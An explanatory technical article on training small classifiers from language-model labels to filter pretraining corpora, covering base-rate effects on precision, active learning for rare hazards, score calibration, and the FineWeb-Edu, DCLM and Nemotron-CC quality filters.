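# Training small classifiers on language-model labels to find hazardous documents in pretraining data

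## How a language model's labels become a classifier for a whole corpus

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, by predicting the next word across a corpus of hundreds of millions of web pages, papers and books. Pretraining data filtering means removing documents from this corpus. Developers have long filtered for quality, and a newer aim is to remove hazardous documents, such as pages that would help a reader make a biological weapon, so that the model never learns what is in them. To find these pages, developers usually have a large language model (the judge) label a sample of documents, then train a much smaller model (the student) to imitate the judge and label the rest of the corpus with less computation. Researchers call this training method distillation.

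Several AI companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most safeguards act on a model that already has the knowledge, either by training it further to refuse certain requests or by using a second model to screen its inputs and outputs. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that attackers can easily get around these measures with carefully designed prompts or a little extra training, because the model still has the capability. The problem is worse for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, turned to filtering pretraining data. However, they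 found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Some of the knowledge is also dual-use, as Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, so the same page may help both a weapon maker and an honest biologist.

Filtering a large corpus by having the judge label every document can cost millions of dollars. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost for FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus of educational web pages from which they wanted to keep only elementary-school material. Their set of prompts for Google's Gemini 3 Flash cost $0.0066 per text sample, so labelling all 6.95 billion samples would cost about $46 million. Using a single optimised prompt, at $0.0017 per sample, would reduce the total to about $12 million. A developer who then changed the definition of the hazard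 would have to pay to label the corpus again.

Scoring a corpus with a student costs orders of magnitude less than scoring it with the judge. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, used 6,000 hours on H100 graphics processors (GPUs) to score 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than eleven times the size of FineWeb-Edu. Even at ten dollars per GPU-hour, that would cost $60,000. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, ran a safety classifier over 1.15 trillion tokens in about 579 GPU-hours. Both runs processed about two billion tokens or more per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues' entire filtering effort, including the judge's labels and the student's training, took 0.83% of the computation used to train the model itself.

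### From rubric to audit

The work starts with a rubric, a written definition of what counts as hazardous. Without one, people disagree more than a raw percentage suggests. For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), two linguistics students each decided whether to remove each of 500 sentences, weighing the harm of keeping a text against the harm of deleting it. They agreed on 85%, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.46, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 72% agreement. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which automatic filters disagreed, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary web text. But a rubric has to settle borderline cases, such as whether a history of the 2001 anthrax letters or a vaccine laboratory's protocol for growing a virus counts as hazardous.

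Rubrics vary a good deal. Penedo and colleagues wrote an additive rubric for educational value, which gives a page one point for each criterion it meets, up to five. Li and colleagues started from American school standards and had software rewrite and test the prompts. Experimenters also often replace the real hazard with a harmless proxy domain. Rathi and Radford, for example, removed medical text because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities.

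The next step is to choose a sample of documents for the language model to label. Penedo and colleagues drew 460,000 web pages at random, which works when the target content is common. If only one page in a thousand were hazardous, a random sample of that size would contain about 460 hazardous pages, so developers of hazard filters have to search for examples.

The judge or experts then label the sample. A label from an expert or an expert-curated collection is called a gold label, and developers treat it as correct when they measure everything else. Gold labels are scarce, so O'Brien and colleagues combined expert-collected scientific papers with about 75,000 web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

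The simplest label is yes or no. It is easy to check against an expert's verdict, but it doesn't record degree, so a page that mentions a toxin in passing and a page that explains how to make it may both be labeled "yes". A graded score preserves the difference. Penedo and colleagues had their judge score pages from 0 to 5, and the safety classifier that Minder and colleagues used has six levels from safe to severe. With graded scores, a developer can choose the cutoff after collecting the labels.

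A probability between 0 and 1 is finer still. It usually comes from the student, which outputs one for each new document even if it was trained on yes-or-no labels. Developers can also ask the judge for its confidence, but Li and colleagues found that Gemini's stated confidences poorly matched how often its answers were right. Weighting the votes of several prompts by confidence did no better than a simple majority vote.

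Training the student is the most routine step. Penedo and colleagues fitted a linear model to the vectors that a small existing language model produced for each page, without changing that model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues retrained all the weights of ModernBERT, a small encoder (a language model that turns text into vectors for classification). Either way, the developer holds back part of the labelled sample to check the student. For FineWeb-Edu, this was 50,000 of the 460,000 pages.

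The student gives each document a score, and the developer has to choose a threshold, the score above which a document goes. (For educational quality it works the other way round, and the high scorers stay.) Two numbers describe the trade. *Precision* is the share of flagged documents that are truly hazardous. *Recall* is the share of hazardous documents that the classifier flags. A lower threshold raises recall and usually costs precision. *F1* folds the two into one figure, their harmonic mean:

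F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It can never exceed twice the lower of the two, so a classifier cannot make up for terrible precision with excellent recall.

Developers have chosen thresholds in different ways. Rathi and Radford took the one that gave the highest F1 on held-out documents. Penedo and colleagues trained language models on text filtered at several thresholds and kept a score of 3, which gave the best balance across benchmarks. This is a more direct test, since the trained model is what matters, but it requires a training run for each candidate. Chen and colleagues also compared trained models, used the threshold to trade safety against usefulness, and reported their main result at 0.939. O'Brien and colleagues settled on 0.0105, which removed about 5% of the documents in the last phase of training. Each classifier has its own scale, so the gap between 0.939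 and 0.0105 doesn't measure how much stricter one filter is than the other, and a threshold chosen for one classifier can't be carried over to another.

Running the student over the corpus then takes mostly computing time. Long documents are one complication, because an encoder can process only a limited amount of text at once. O'Brien and colleagues split long documents into chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk scored above the threshold, which gives longer documents more chances to be flagged.

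In the last step, people or a stronger model audit a sample of the small classifier's outputs. Audits matter because scores on the held-out sample can be very misleading when the hazard is rare. Li and colleagues also ran their filter on a collection of school texts that they hadn't used to build it.

### The same classifier at two base rates

Suppose a student classifier flags 95% of hazardous documents (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones (its false-positive rate). A developer tests it on a balanced set of 1,000 hazardous and 1,000 harmless documents, then runs it on a corpus of 410 million documents, about the number that O'Brien and colleagues used for pretraining. Suppose also that the base rate, the share of documents in the corpus that are truly hazardous, is 0.1%, a figure chosen for illustration.

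| | Balanced test set | Corpus at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 1,000 | 410,000 |
| Harmless documents | 1,000 | 409,590,000 |
| Hazardous, flagged | 950 | 389,500 |
| Hazardous, missed | 50 | 20,500 |
| Harmless, flagged | 10 | 4,095,900 |
| Precision | 950 / 960 = 99% | 389,500 / 4,485,400 = 8.7% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.16 |

On the test set, F1 is 2 × 0.990 × 0.95 / (0.990 + 0.95), or about 0.97. On the corpus, it is 2 × 0.087 × 0.95 / (0.087 + 0.95), or about 0.16. The classifier is the same in both columns, but harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones in the corpus by 999 to 1, so wrongly flagging 1% of the harmless documents produces about ten times as many false positives as there are hazardous documents.

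*PhreshPhish* (2025), which presents a dataset of phishing websites, gives the general rule. With recall R, false-positive rate FPR and base rate r,

precision = R × r / (R × r + FPR × (1 − r))

A lower base rate reduces a classifier's precision but leaves its recall and false-positive rate unchanged. This assumes that the harmless documents in the test resemble those in the corpus, which is often untrue. The student in the example would reach 91% precision at a base rate of 10% and 49% at 1%. F1 also falls because it is calculated partly from precision, and *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) derives this from a similar formula.

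Measurements from other fields follow the rule closely. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports one detector's precision on three pools of data. Precision was 1.00 and 0.91 in the two pools where nearly everything was a true case, but 0.183 in the third, where only 10.5% of items were true cases. The formula predicted 0.177 for the third pool. Treating precision as a fixed property of the detector and averaging the first two results would have given about 0.955.

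The base rate can also change which classifier looks better. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a comparison of detectors for AI-generated images, the calculated precision at a base rate of 1% was 57% for a single detector and 13% for an ensemble of several detectors, because the ensemble's false-positive rate was more than nine times as high. The paper recommends deriving the threshold from the actual base rate.

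Minder and colleagues found a similar problem in a real pretraining corpus. They had Claude Opus 4.6 relabel 975 web documents that their safety classifier had rated "severe", its top class. Opus rated 2.7% of them severe and 61% benign. Typical false alarms were domain-registration records, piracy keywords, safety data sheets and source code. The top class held 1.0% of all distinct documents, so the confirmed severe documents make up about 0.03% of the corpus, an even lower base rate than in the example. Part of the gap may exist because Opus applied the scale more strictly than the classifier's training labels did, but that is unlikely to explain false alarms such as domain records.

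That audit covered only documents that the classifier had scored as harmful, so it measures precision but not how many hazardous pages scored low. Estimating that number takes a very large sample because misses are rare. In the worked example, the 20,500 missed documents lie among about 405 million unflagged ones, or about one in 20,000. An auditor who checked 20,000 unflagged documents at random would expect to find only one miss, too few to estimate recall.

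A published F1 therefore means little unless the reader knows what mix of documents it was measured on. The student for FineWeb-Edu scored 0.82 and the small weapons classifier of Chen and colleagues scored 0.94, but these scores can't be compared directly because the test sets were so different. Penedo and colleagues tested the FineWeb-Edu student on randomly drawn web pages, so educational pages were as common in the test as they would be in use. Such pages are not rare, and the filter kept about 9% of the tokens. Chen and colleagues tested on synthetic documents, made by prompting a model to answer harmful and harmless exam questions. Their 0.94 would carry over to the web only if the web had the same mix and the same kind of text. The 0.82 has a different weakness. Its reference labels were the judge's own, so it measures fidelity, which is how closely the student follows the judge, whether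 or not the judge is right.

The false-positive rate is more useful, together with the number of harmless documents used to measure it. At a base rate of 0.1%, the student in the example would need a false-positive rate of about 0.095%, or roughly one harmless document in a thousand, for half of its flags to be correct. For 90% of them to be correct, it would need a rate of about one in 9,500. A test set with 1,000 harmless documents is too small to distinguish these two classifiers, because the expected number of false positives is about one for the first and 0.1 for the second.

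A filter with an F1 of 0.16 can still be useful. The one in the example removes 95% of the hazardous documents and about 1% of the harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues also preferred to remove too much rather than let hazardous text through. The developer could also afford to have a judge re-label all 4.5 million flagged documents. At the $0.0017 per sample that Li and colleagues paid for their single prompt, this would cost under $8,000 if each document were as short as one of those samples. Which harmless documents the filter removes matters more. Losing a random 1% of the web would do little harm, but a hazard filter's mistakes are likely to fall on text that resembles the hazard, and the four million harmless documents removed could include a large part of the legitimate writing on viruses and vaccines.

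## 2021 to 2023: finding rare harmful documents to label

If 0.001% of documents were hazardous instead of 0.1%, a random sample of 460,000 would contain about five hazardous documents instead of 460. Five are enough to start a search but not to train a reliable filter. Collecting 1,000 hazardous documents by random sampling would take 100 million labels. At a minute per label, a person would need about 800 working years. A language-model judge would cost $170,000 at the $0.0017 per sample that Li and colleagues paid.

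Developers of content filters had to find rare harmful examples before language models were good enough to label them. They usually used active learning. People labelled a small seed set, and the developers trained a classifier on it and used the classifier to pick the next batch to label from the unlabelled corpus. They then retrained the classifier with the new labels, repeating the process until the labelling budget ran out. OpenAI filtered images this way in 2021 and 2022 and used a similar loop for text in 2022.

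### OpenAI's image filters

*GLIDE* (2021) describes an OpenAI image generator. Before training the version it released, the team removed images of people, violent objects and hate symbols. People are common in photographs, so several thousand random images contained enough examples. For violent objects, the team used CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a phrase, to search the dataset for words such as "weapon". They collected a few hundred positive and negative examples and fitted a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes, to CLIP's image vectors. They then labelled images near the boundary and retrained the classifier, repeating this several times, and shifted the final boundary until the classifier missed fewer than 1% of the positives.

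The violence filter missed no violent images in a separate batch of 1,024 images, but this is weak evidence if the batch was random. If 1% of the images were violent, the batch would have contained about ten, and a filter that misses a tenth of violent images would still catch all of them about one time in three.

The hate-symbol filter shows how much a classifier can depend on its seed examples. CLIP searches found very few relevant images, so the team took pictures of the swastika and the Confederate flag from a search engine. Labelling images near the classifier's decision boundary then added more negatives but no positives. The filter missed under 1% of the curated pictures, but the team expected that other hateful symbols remained in the training data.

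In 2022, OpenAI described the classifiers it used to filter the hundreds of millions of captioned images that trained DALL·E 2, an image generator. Staff wrote a specification for violent and sexual images, gathered a few hundred positive and negative examples for each category, and improved the classifiers through active learning. They used separate procedures to reduce false positives and false negatives.

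To reduce false positives, they retrained the classifier on harmless images it had confused with violent or sexual ones. To find these images, they lowered the threshold until the classifier caught nearly every known positive, and people then labelled the images it flagged. Most were harmless, which also spared the labellers from seeing as much harmful material. But the procedure couldn't find violent images that scored below the threshold.

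To find more positives that its image classifier would miss, OpenAI used cross-validation, which means training on part of the labelled data, testing on the rest, and repeating with different splits. It trained hundreds of versions of the classifier and noted which positives they tended to miss when those images were not in the training data. It then searched the unlabelled images for the nearest neighbours of these misses, using vectors that place similar-looking images close together, and had people label the results. An image that resembles a known miss has a good chance of being another one. With many GPUs, the whole step took minutes.

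OpenAI set the final thresholds to favour recall, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model more later than to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images broke no rule. Filtering also made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions, but "man" only 6% less frequent. To compensate, OpenAI trained another classifier to distinguish filtered from unfiltered data, then gave more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filters had made rarer. This reduced both changes to about 1%.

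### OpenAI's text moderation loop

Markov, Zhang and colleagues built the text classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service and described it in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022). The classifier covers sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. In a sample of user prompts, only 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% hateful threats.

In each round, the team scored a large random sample of user traffic with the latest classifier. They then gave labellers some documents chosen at random, some from those that scored above a threshold for each category, and some that scored closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. They also adjusted the mixture so that the most common kinds of traffic did not dominate.

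To test the active learning loop, Markov and colleagues trained two series of classifiers, both starting from 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 production samples and added about 2,000 to each training set. They chose these samples by active learning for one series and at random for the other.

| Content | Share of random samples | Share of actively chosen samples | Gain |
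|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3× |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6× |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1× |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1× |
| Any undesired content | 3.4% | about 40% | about 12× |

For hateful threats, the gain means about 13 examples in every 2,000 labeled samples instead of fewer than one. Active learning also improved the classifier more than random sampling did in every category, by up to ten times for rare ones. The size of that improvement is uncertain because the validation set had about 5,500 production samples, which would include only one or two hateful threats if they were chosen at random. The experiment also tested the three sources of documents together, so developers can't tell from it which of them produced the gains.

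### What each selection rule misses

The seed usually comes from a keyword or topic search. O'Brien and colleagues later used a blocklist of biology terms to decide which documents to examine. Keyword searches take little compute, but they miss pages that use code words, another language or a plain description of the same thing. They can also skew the seed in ways that are hard to predict. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) give the example of a search for news about contraception. Articles that use the term "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic perspectives, even though it looks like a precise search term.

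Uncertainty sampling, which means labelling documents that score near 0.5, can make a skewed seed set worse. Those documents lie close to the classifier's boundary, so their labels help show where it should go. But a hazard unlike those in the seed set may score near zero, and then nobody labels it.

Silcock and Löwe tested this on social media comments, of which 1.34% were hate speech against a religious group. Their seed had 50 hateful comments, all about Muslims, and 50 harmless ones. After ten rounds of 100 labels each, the final classifier caught 2% of the hate speech against other religions with uncertainty sampling, compared with 17% with random sampling.

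The best rule in that test was discriminative active learning. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled documents from unlabelled ones, then picks the documents that look least like the labelled ones. Of the 101 hateful comments the rule selected, 94 targeted the other religions. The final hate-speech classifier caught 55% of the hate speech against those religions, but the test set had only 63 such comments, and precision stayed below 0.2 with every rule.

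In an easier task with news articles, the seed's positives were all world news. Uncertainty sampling still produced a classifier that caught 90% of the sports articles in the target class, compared with 56% for random sampling. Discriminative active learning did as well on sports, but it found only 83 target articles to label, compared with 219 for uncertainty sampling, and its classifier was less precise. A weapons filter that has to cover viruses, toxins and nerve agents is probably closer to the hate-speech task, since these subjects share little vocabulary and harmful documents are hard to distinguish from harmless ones.

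Nearest-neighbour search is better suited to very large collections. In *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts*, Coleman, Chou and colleagues (2020) turned every image into a vector and built an index to find similar vectors quickly. Each search began with five positive and 95 negative examples. The candidates for labelling were limited to the nearest neighbours of images already labelled, usually 100 for each, and each newly labelled image added its neighbours to the pool. On ImageNet, a standard image collection, the target concepts made up 0.11% to 0.20% of the images. When they labelled the candidates that the classifier scored highest, they found 74% of the positives after labelling about 0.31% of the collection. On a collection of 10 billion images, selecting each batch to label took seconds on one machine.

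Such a search spreads outwards from the seed, so it may never reach a separate cluster of hazards. Coleman and colleagues found that it worked much better for compact concepts such as "monster truck" than for scattered ones such as "electric blue". They also found that collecting the most positives didn't give the best classifier. Uncertainty sampling found only 57% of the positives on ImageNet, but the resulting classifiers were just as accurate. A developer may therefore need a different selection rule for collecting hazards to test with than for collecting training data.

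Synthetic positive examples can help when a search finds almost no real ones. Markov and colleagues had GPT-3 write texts about self-harm from templates that varied the narrator, the type of text and the writing level. They used these texts to train the first classifier and the labellers. For categories that stayed rare after several rounds, they showed the model real examples, asked for more and sent the results to labellers. But the classifier got worse when they added twice as many unchecked synthetic texts as existing labelled examples. Synthetic text also covers only what the prompt writer thought to ask for, so it can't reveal an unknown kind of hazard.

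### Keeping a random slice

These selection rules all change the mix of documents, so the labelled set no longer shows how common the hazard is. About 40% of the samples that Markov and colleagues selected were undesired, compared with 3.4% of random samples. A developer who estimated the base rate from the selected set would overstate it about twelvefold. A random sample avoids this error and also gives hazards unlike the seed examples some chance of reaching a labeller.

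Random samples have to be large because harmful documents are rare. An estimate based on 100 harmful documents has a 95% margin of error of about 20% of its value in either direction. Finding 100 would take about 100,000 random documents if 0.1% of them are harmful, and about 10 million if 0.001% are.

Stratified sampling by score needs fewer labels. Suppose a developer has a million documents, of which 10,000 score above some cutoff, and labels 1,000 from each side of it. The high-scoring sample contains 50 hazards and the low-scoring sample contains one. Scaling each count up to its group gives 500 hazards above the cutoff and 990 below it, or 0.149% of the corpus. The single hazard in the low-scoring sample accounts for two-thirds of that estimate. If the sample had not included it, the estimate would have been 0.05%, so the low-scoring group needs many more labels than its low yield of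 hazards would suggest.

Pinterest uses a smoother version to estimate how often its users see content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, give each item a sampling weight that rises with its views and its risk score. In a pretraining corpus every document counts once, so the views drop out and the weight of document i is

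wᵢ = sᵢ^γ + ε

Here sᵢ is the risk score, γ sets how strongly the sample favours high scores, and ε is a small positive number that gives every document some chance of selection. That chance on each draw is pᵢ = wᵢ / Σw. If yᵢ is 1 for a hazardous document and 0 for a harmless one, the estimated base rate is

Σ(yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ(1 / pᵢ)

with both sums taken over the labelled sample. Dividing by pᵢ cancels the extra attention to high scores, so a poor risk score makes the estimate noisier without biasing it.

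According to the revised version of the paper, this sampling raised the share of violating items in the labelled sample 6- to 11-fold in production. In a simulation in the same revision, moving from γ = 0 to γ = 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%, but at γ = 4 the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. At γ = 4, the sampling favours high scores so strongly that the few low-scoring items in the sample carry very large weights.

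### Training with more hazards than the corpus has

The training set also needs harmless documents, usually more of them than hazardous ones. Coleman and colleagues used 19 negatives for each positive in their seed sets because the extra negatives slightly improved results on validation data. To train a filter that picks manufacturing text out of the web, *ManufactuBERT* (Armingaud and Besançon, 2025) used ten random web documents for each positive.

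A classifier trained on 1,000 hazardous and 10,000 harmless documents can reach 91% accuracy on them by labeling every document harmless. Class weights counter this by increasing the loss for errors on the rare class. Silcock and Löwe weighted each class by the inverse of its frequency, which in this example would make each hazardous document count ten times as much as a harmless one.

Another option is to discard negatives until the classes are equal, but this can leave very little data. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tried it on a table of 2,417 records with only 34 positives, which left about 50 records for training. The average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Class weights raised the gap much less, from 0.052 to 0.058 on average over five datasets. Liu used tree-based classifiers on small tables, so the effects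 may differ in size on text.

The classifier also needs hard negatives, which are harmless documents that resemble the hazardous ones. If all its negatives are random web pages, it learns to separate virology from recipes but not weapons work from vaccine work. OpenAI collected hard negatives to reduce false positives in its DALL·E 2 filters.

Markov and colleagues made some hard negatives by hand after an early classifier labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful. They wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with a demographic group or an object such as a black blanket, so that neither the insult nor the word "black" was enough to make a sentence hateful. Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the area under the classifier's precision–recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, where 1 is a perfect score. Equivalent hard negatives for a biology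 filter would be vaccine protocols and the safety data sheets that caused false alarms for Minder and colleagues.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

A classifier trained on an enriched sample gives scores that are too high for the corpus. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) explains that many training methods assume the same mix of classes in training and in use, so the probabilities need adjusting when the mix differs. The standard adjustment assumes that the share of each class changes but the distribution of documents within each class stays the same, which *Shift Happens* (2021) calls prior probability shift.

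Let s be the classifier's score, t the share of hazardous documents in training and r the base rate in the corpus. Bayes' theorem then gives

corrected odds = [s / (1 − s)] × [r / (1 − r)] ÷ [t / (1 − t)]

corrected probability = corrected odds / (1 + corrected odds)

Suppose half of the training documents are hazardous, the base rate is 0.1%, and a document scores 0.9. The training odds are 1, so the corrected odds are 9 × 0.001001 ÷ 1, or about 0.009, and the corrected probability is about 0.9%. A document would need to score 0.999 to have an even chance of being hazardous.

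Class weights have a similar effect to extra copies of the rare documents, so t should be the weighted share. In the example where each of the 1,000 hazardous documents counts ten times, t is 50%, not 9%.

The correction doesn't change how the documents rank. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) notes that with two classes, it is equivalent to moving the threshold. A developer who sets the threshold by measuring recall can therefore skip it. It matters if the developer uses the scores as probabilities, for example to predict how many of the removed documents were hazardous.

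Active learning undermines the formula's assumption because it selects negatives that are harder to classify than typical web pages and positives that resemble the seed. Synthetic positives also undermine it. Liu found that the formula corrected the scores after negatives were discarded but not after synthetic positives were added, because the synthetic positives changed what the positive class looked like as well as its size.

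Fitting a curve from the scores to the observed frequencies in held-out data worked for Liu, cutting the average gap from 0.061 to 0.021. For a rare hazard, the held-out data would have to come from the random slice or a score-weighted sample, with each document weighted by 1/pᵢ.

### A language model in the labeller's place

In 2023, researchers began to replace the human labeller in this loop with a language model. The survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025) lists FreeAL and LLMaAA among the early systems. *Applying LLMs to Active Learning* (2025) describes text classifiers trained without any human labels. A GPT model labels the selected documents, and a small classifier trained on those labels classifies documents in bulk.

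Google's advertising teams reduce the number of ads they need to label by grouping similar ones. Fuxman, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, removed duplicates, clustered the remaining ads, had a language model review one ad from each cluster and copied its label to the rest of the cluster. However, a harmful ad in a mostly harmless cluster gets the wrong label.

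Other systems reserve human labeling for difficult cases. Krause and Chang (2025), in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, had a language model label a large set of ads as clickbait or benign. They clustered the two groups separately, looked for where the clusters overlapped, and sent experts pairs of similar ads with opposite labels from the model. They then retrained the model on the experts' labels and repeated the process for five or six rounds.

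Krause and Chang compared models trained on 250 to 450 of these expert labels with models trained on about 100,000 crowdsourced ones. Training on the small set instead of the large one raised a 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, from 0.36 to 0.56 on one task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on a harder one. A 1.8-billion-parameter model hardly changed on either. The small sets were both better chosen and better labelled, so the comparison doesn't separate the two effects. The crowd's agreement with the experts was only 0.59 on the first task and 0.41 on the harder one. Another limitation is that an ad the first model wrongly labelled benign would reach an expert only if it was close to one the model had flagged.

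Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, combined a large model's predictions with the small classifier's. When the combined prediction had high confidence, they kept the large model's label, and they sent some of the uncertain items to people to label. They report saving more than half of the labelling cost, but the advantage was clearer on images than on text. On one set of news articles, with labels for 10% of the data, their method reached 82% balanced accuracy and an older active-learning rule reached 86%. Their large model labelled text poorly, scoring 53% on a two-way sentiment task where guessing would give 50%, so a stronger model might give better results.

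Cheap labels also make large random slices affordable. At $0.0017 each, 10 million labels would cost $17,000, and at a base rate of 0.001% the slice would contain about 100 hazardous documents. But a judge that wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless documents would add about 10,000 false positives, making the hazard look about a hundred times as common as it is. Dobi and colleagues give a correction for this:

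true rate = (measured rate − f) / (R − f)

where f is the judge's false-positive rate and R is its recall. At such a low base rate, the correction demands an extremely precise value of f. If the developer's estimate of f were off by a tenth, or 0.01 percentage points, the error would be ten times the base rate itself. Pinterest's team therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, and when the measured rate jumps, experts check the flagged items that affect the estimate most. A filter developer could have experts check all 10,000 or so flagged documents, which at a minute each would take about 170 hours.

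## 2024: language-model scores for educational quality as training labels

Training a small classifier on a language model's labels became standard practice in 2024 as a way to find the most useful web text for training, not as a safety measure. According to Penedo and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 and Phi-3 had already used the technique to select educational pages, but those models' training datasets are not public. Penedo's team, at the open-source AI company Hugging Face, published its prompt, its classifier and the filtered corpus, FineWeb-Edu, and other developers soon copied the method.

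### The FineWeb-Edu recipe

The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, scored each page for its value in teaching schoolchildren. It added up points as it read:

- one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements;
- a second if the page touches on matters relevant to education, but in a superficial or disorganised way;
- a third if it is coherent and introduces key concepts from school curricula;
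- a fourth if it resembles a textbook chapter or tutorial at grade-school level;
- a fifth if it is outstanding for teaching at that level and contains nothing complex or off the subject.

Penedo and colleagues prompted the judge for a justification of up to 100 words, followed by the total. They tried several formats, and this one worked better than asking for a single rating from predefined categories. They told the judge to concentrate on school-level knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

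The 460,000 pages were a random sample from one snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The student is a linear regression on the vector v that a frozen encoder, Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, produces for each page:

predicted score = w · v + b

The team fitted the weights w and the constant b to 410,000 of the labels. They then rounded each prediction to a whole number and kept pages that scored 3 or more.

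The paper reports an F1 of 82% at this threshold, measured against the judge's labels on the other 50,000 pages. Hugging Face's model card for the classifier breaks down its performance by score on 46,867 held-out pages.

| Judge's score | Pages | Share to which the student gave the same score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,694 | 49% |
| 1 | 26,512 | 84% |
| 2 | 10,322 | 61% |
| 3 | 3,407 | 50% |
| 4 | 807 | 35% |
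| 5 | 125 | 1% |

Most errors are small, since the student's predictions usually land near the judge's score. But the figures imply that the student kept at most about 66% of the 4,339 educational pages that the judge would have kept. It gave a 3 to about 1,700 of the pages that the judge scored 3, and its precision at the higher scores implies that it gave a 4 or 5 to at most about 200 more. Even if it also kept every page that the judge scored 4 or 5, the total would be at most about 2,850. The F1 for educational pages would then be below 0.75. If the card and the paper describe the same student, the reported 82% is probably an average of two F1 scores, one for educational pages and one for the rest, which are much easier to classify. That would put recall at about 61% and precision at about 75%.

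The filter still improved test scores when Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb, the unfiltered corpus, or FineWeb-Edu. Filtering raised accuracy on MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from 33% to 37%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model went from 8 points above chance to 12. On ARC, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 46% to 57%. With FineWeb-Edu, the model needed only 38 billion tokens to reach an MMLU score that took about 300 billion with Matrix, the next-best public corpus on that test.

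The filter also changed the corpus's mix of topics, favouring education and history over business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting academic papers and code but worse on general web text and social media, and the benchmark scores did not reflect this change. On a set of tweets in African American English, its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text badly, rose from 247 to 575.

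### DCLM: labels from the source of the text

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), built a filter without scores from a judge. DCLM fixes the training recipe so that researchers can compare datasets fairly. The filter is a fastText classifier, which averages vectors for words and short word sequences and applies a linear layer. The team trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them positive. The positives came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions and answers, and from popular posts on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The negatives were random web pages. The team then kept the highest-scoring 10% of web documents.

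This design assumes that a useful page looks like a good answer to a question and that nearly everything in the chosen collections is good. It needs no judge, but the classifier can learn any difference between the two sources, including layout and tone.

The choice of collection mattered a lot. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 with these positives and 35.7 with positives from Wikipedia, averaged over 22 tasks on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. In a comparison of filters using smaller models, the models scored 30.2 with fastText, 28.6 with a language model prompted about each document, and 27.5 with no quality filter. The team also found that human judgments of quality were of little use for selecting good training data.

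After training on 280 billion tokens, 7-billion-parameter models scored 50.8% on MMLU with DCLM and 37.3% with FineWeb-Edu. The two corpora also differed in how their developers extracted text and removed duplicates, so the gap is only weak evidence of how judge labels compare with source labels.

### Nemotron-CC: several classifiers combined

In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA used two other language models, Mistral 8x22B and Nemotron-340B, to score the same 460,000 pages that Penedo's team had used. They trained a linear classifier on each set of labels and added DCLM's fastText classifier as a third. Each classifier ranked all the documents and sorted them into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19. A document's final score was the highest of its three group numbers, so a document reached the top group if any one classifier put it there.

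To test whether a higher score meant better text, the team continued training a partly trained model with extra data from one of the 20 groups at a time. They then used the results on nine tasks to sort the groups into five quality levels.

They also trained 8-billion-parameter models on the pages that each classifier picked from the same 13 web crawls.

| Classifier | Tokens rated high quality | MMLU | Average of nine other tasks |
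|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| DCLM | 11% | 56.0 | 58.4 |
| Student of Mistral 8x22B | 9% | 53.2 | 58.1 |
| Student of Nemotron-340B | 14% | 54.9 | 58.0 |
| Combination of three | 25% | 56.4 | 59.4 |

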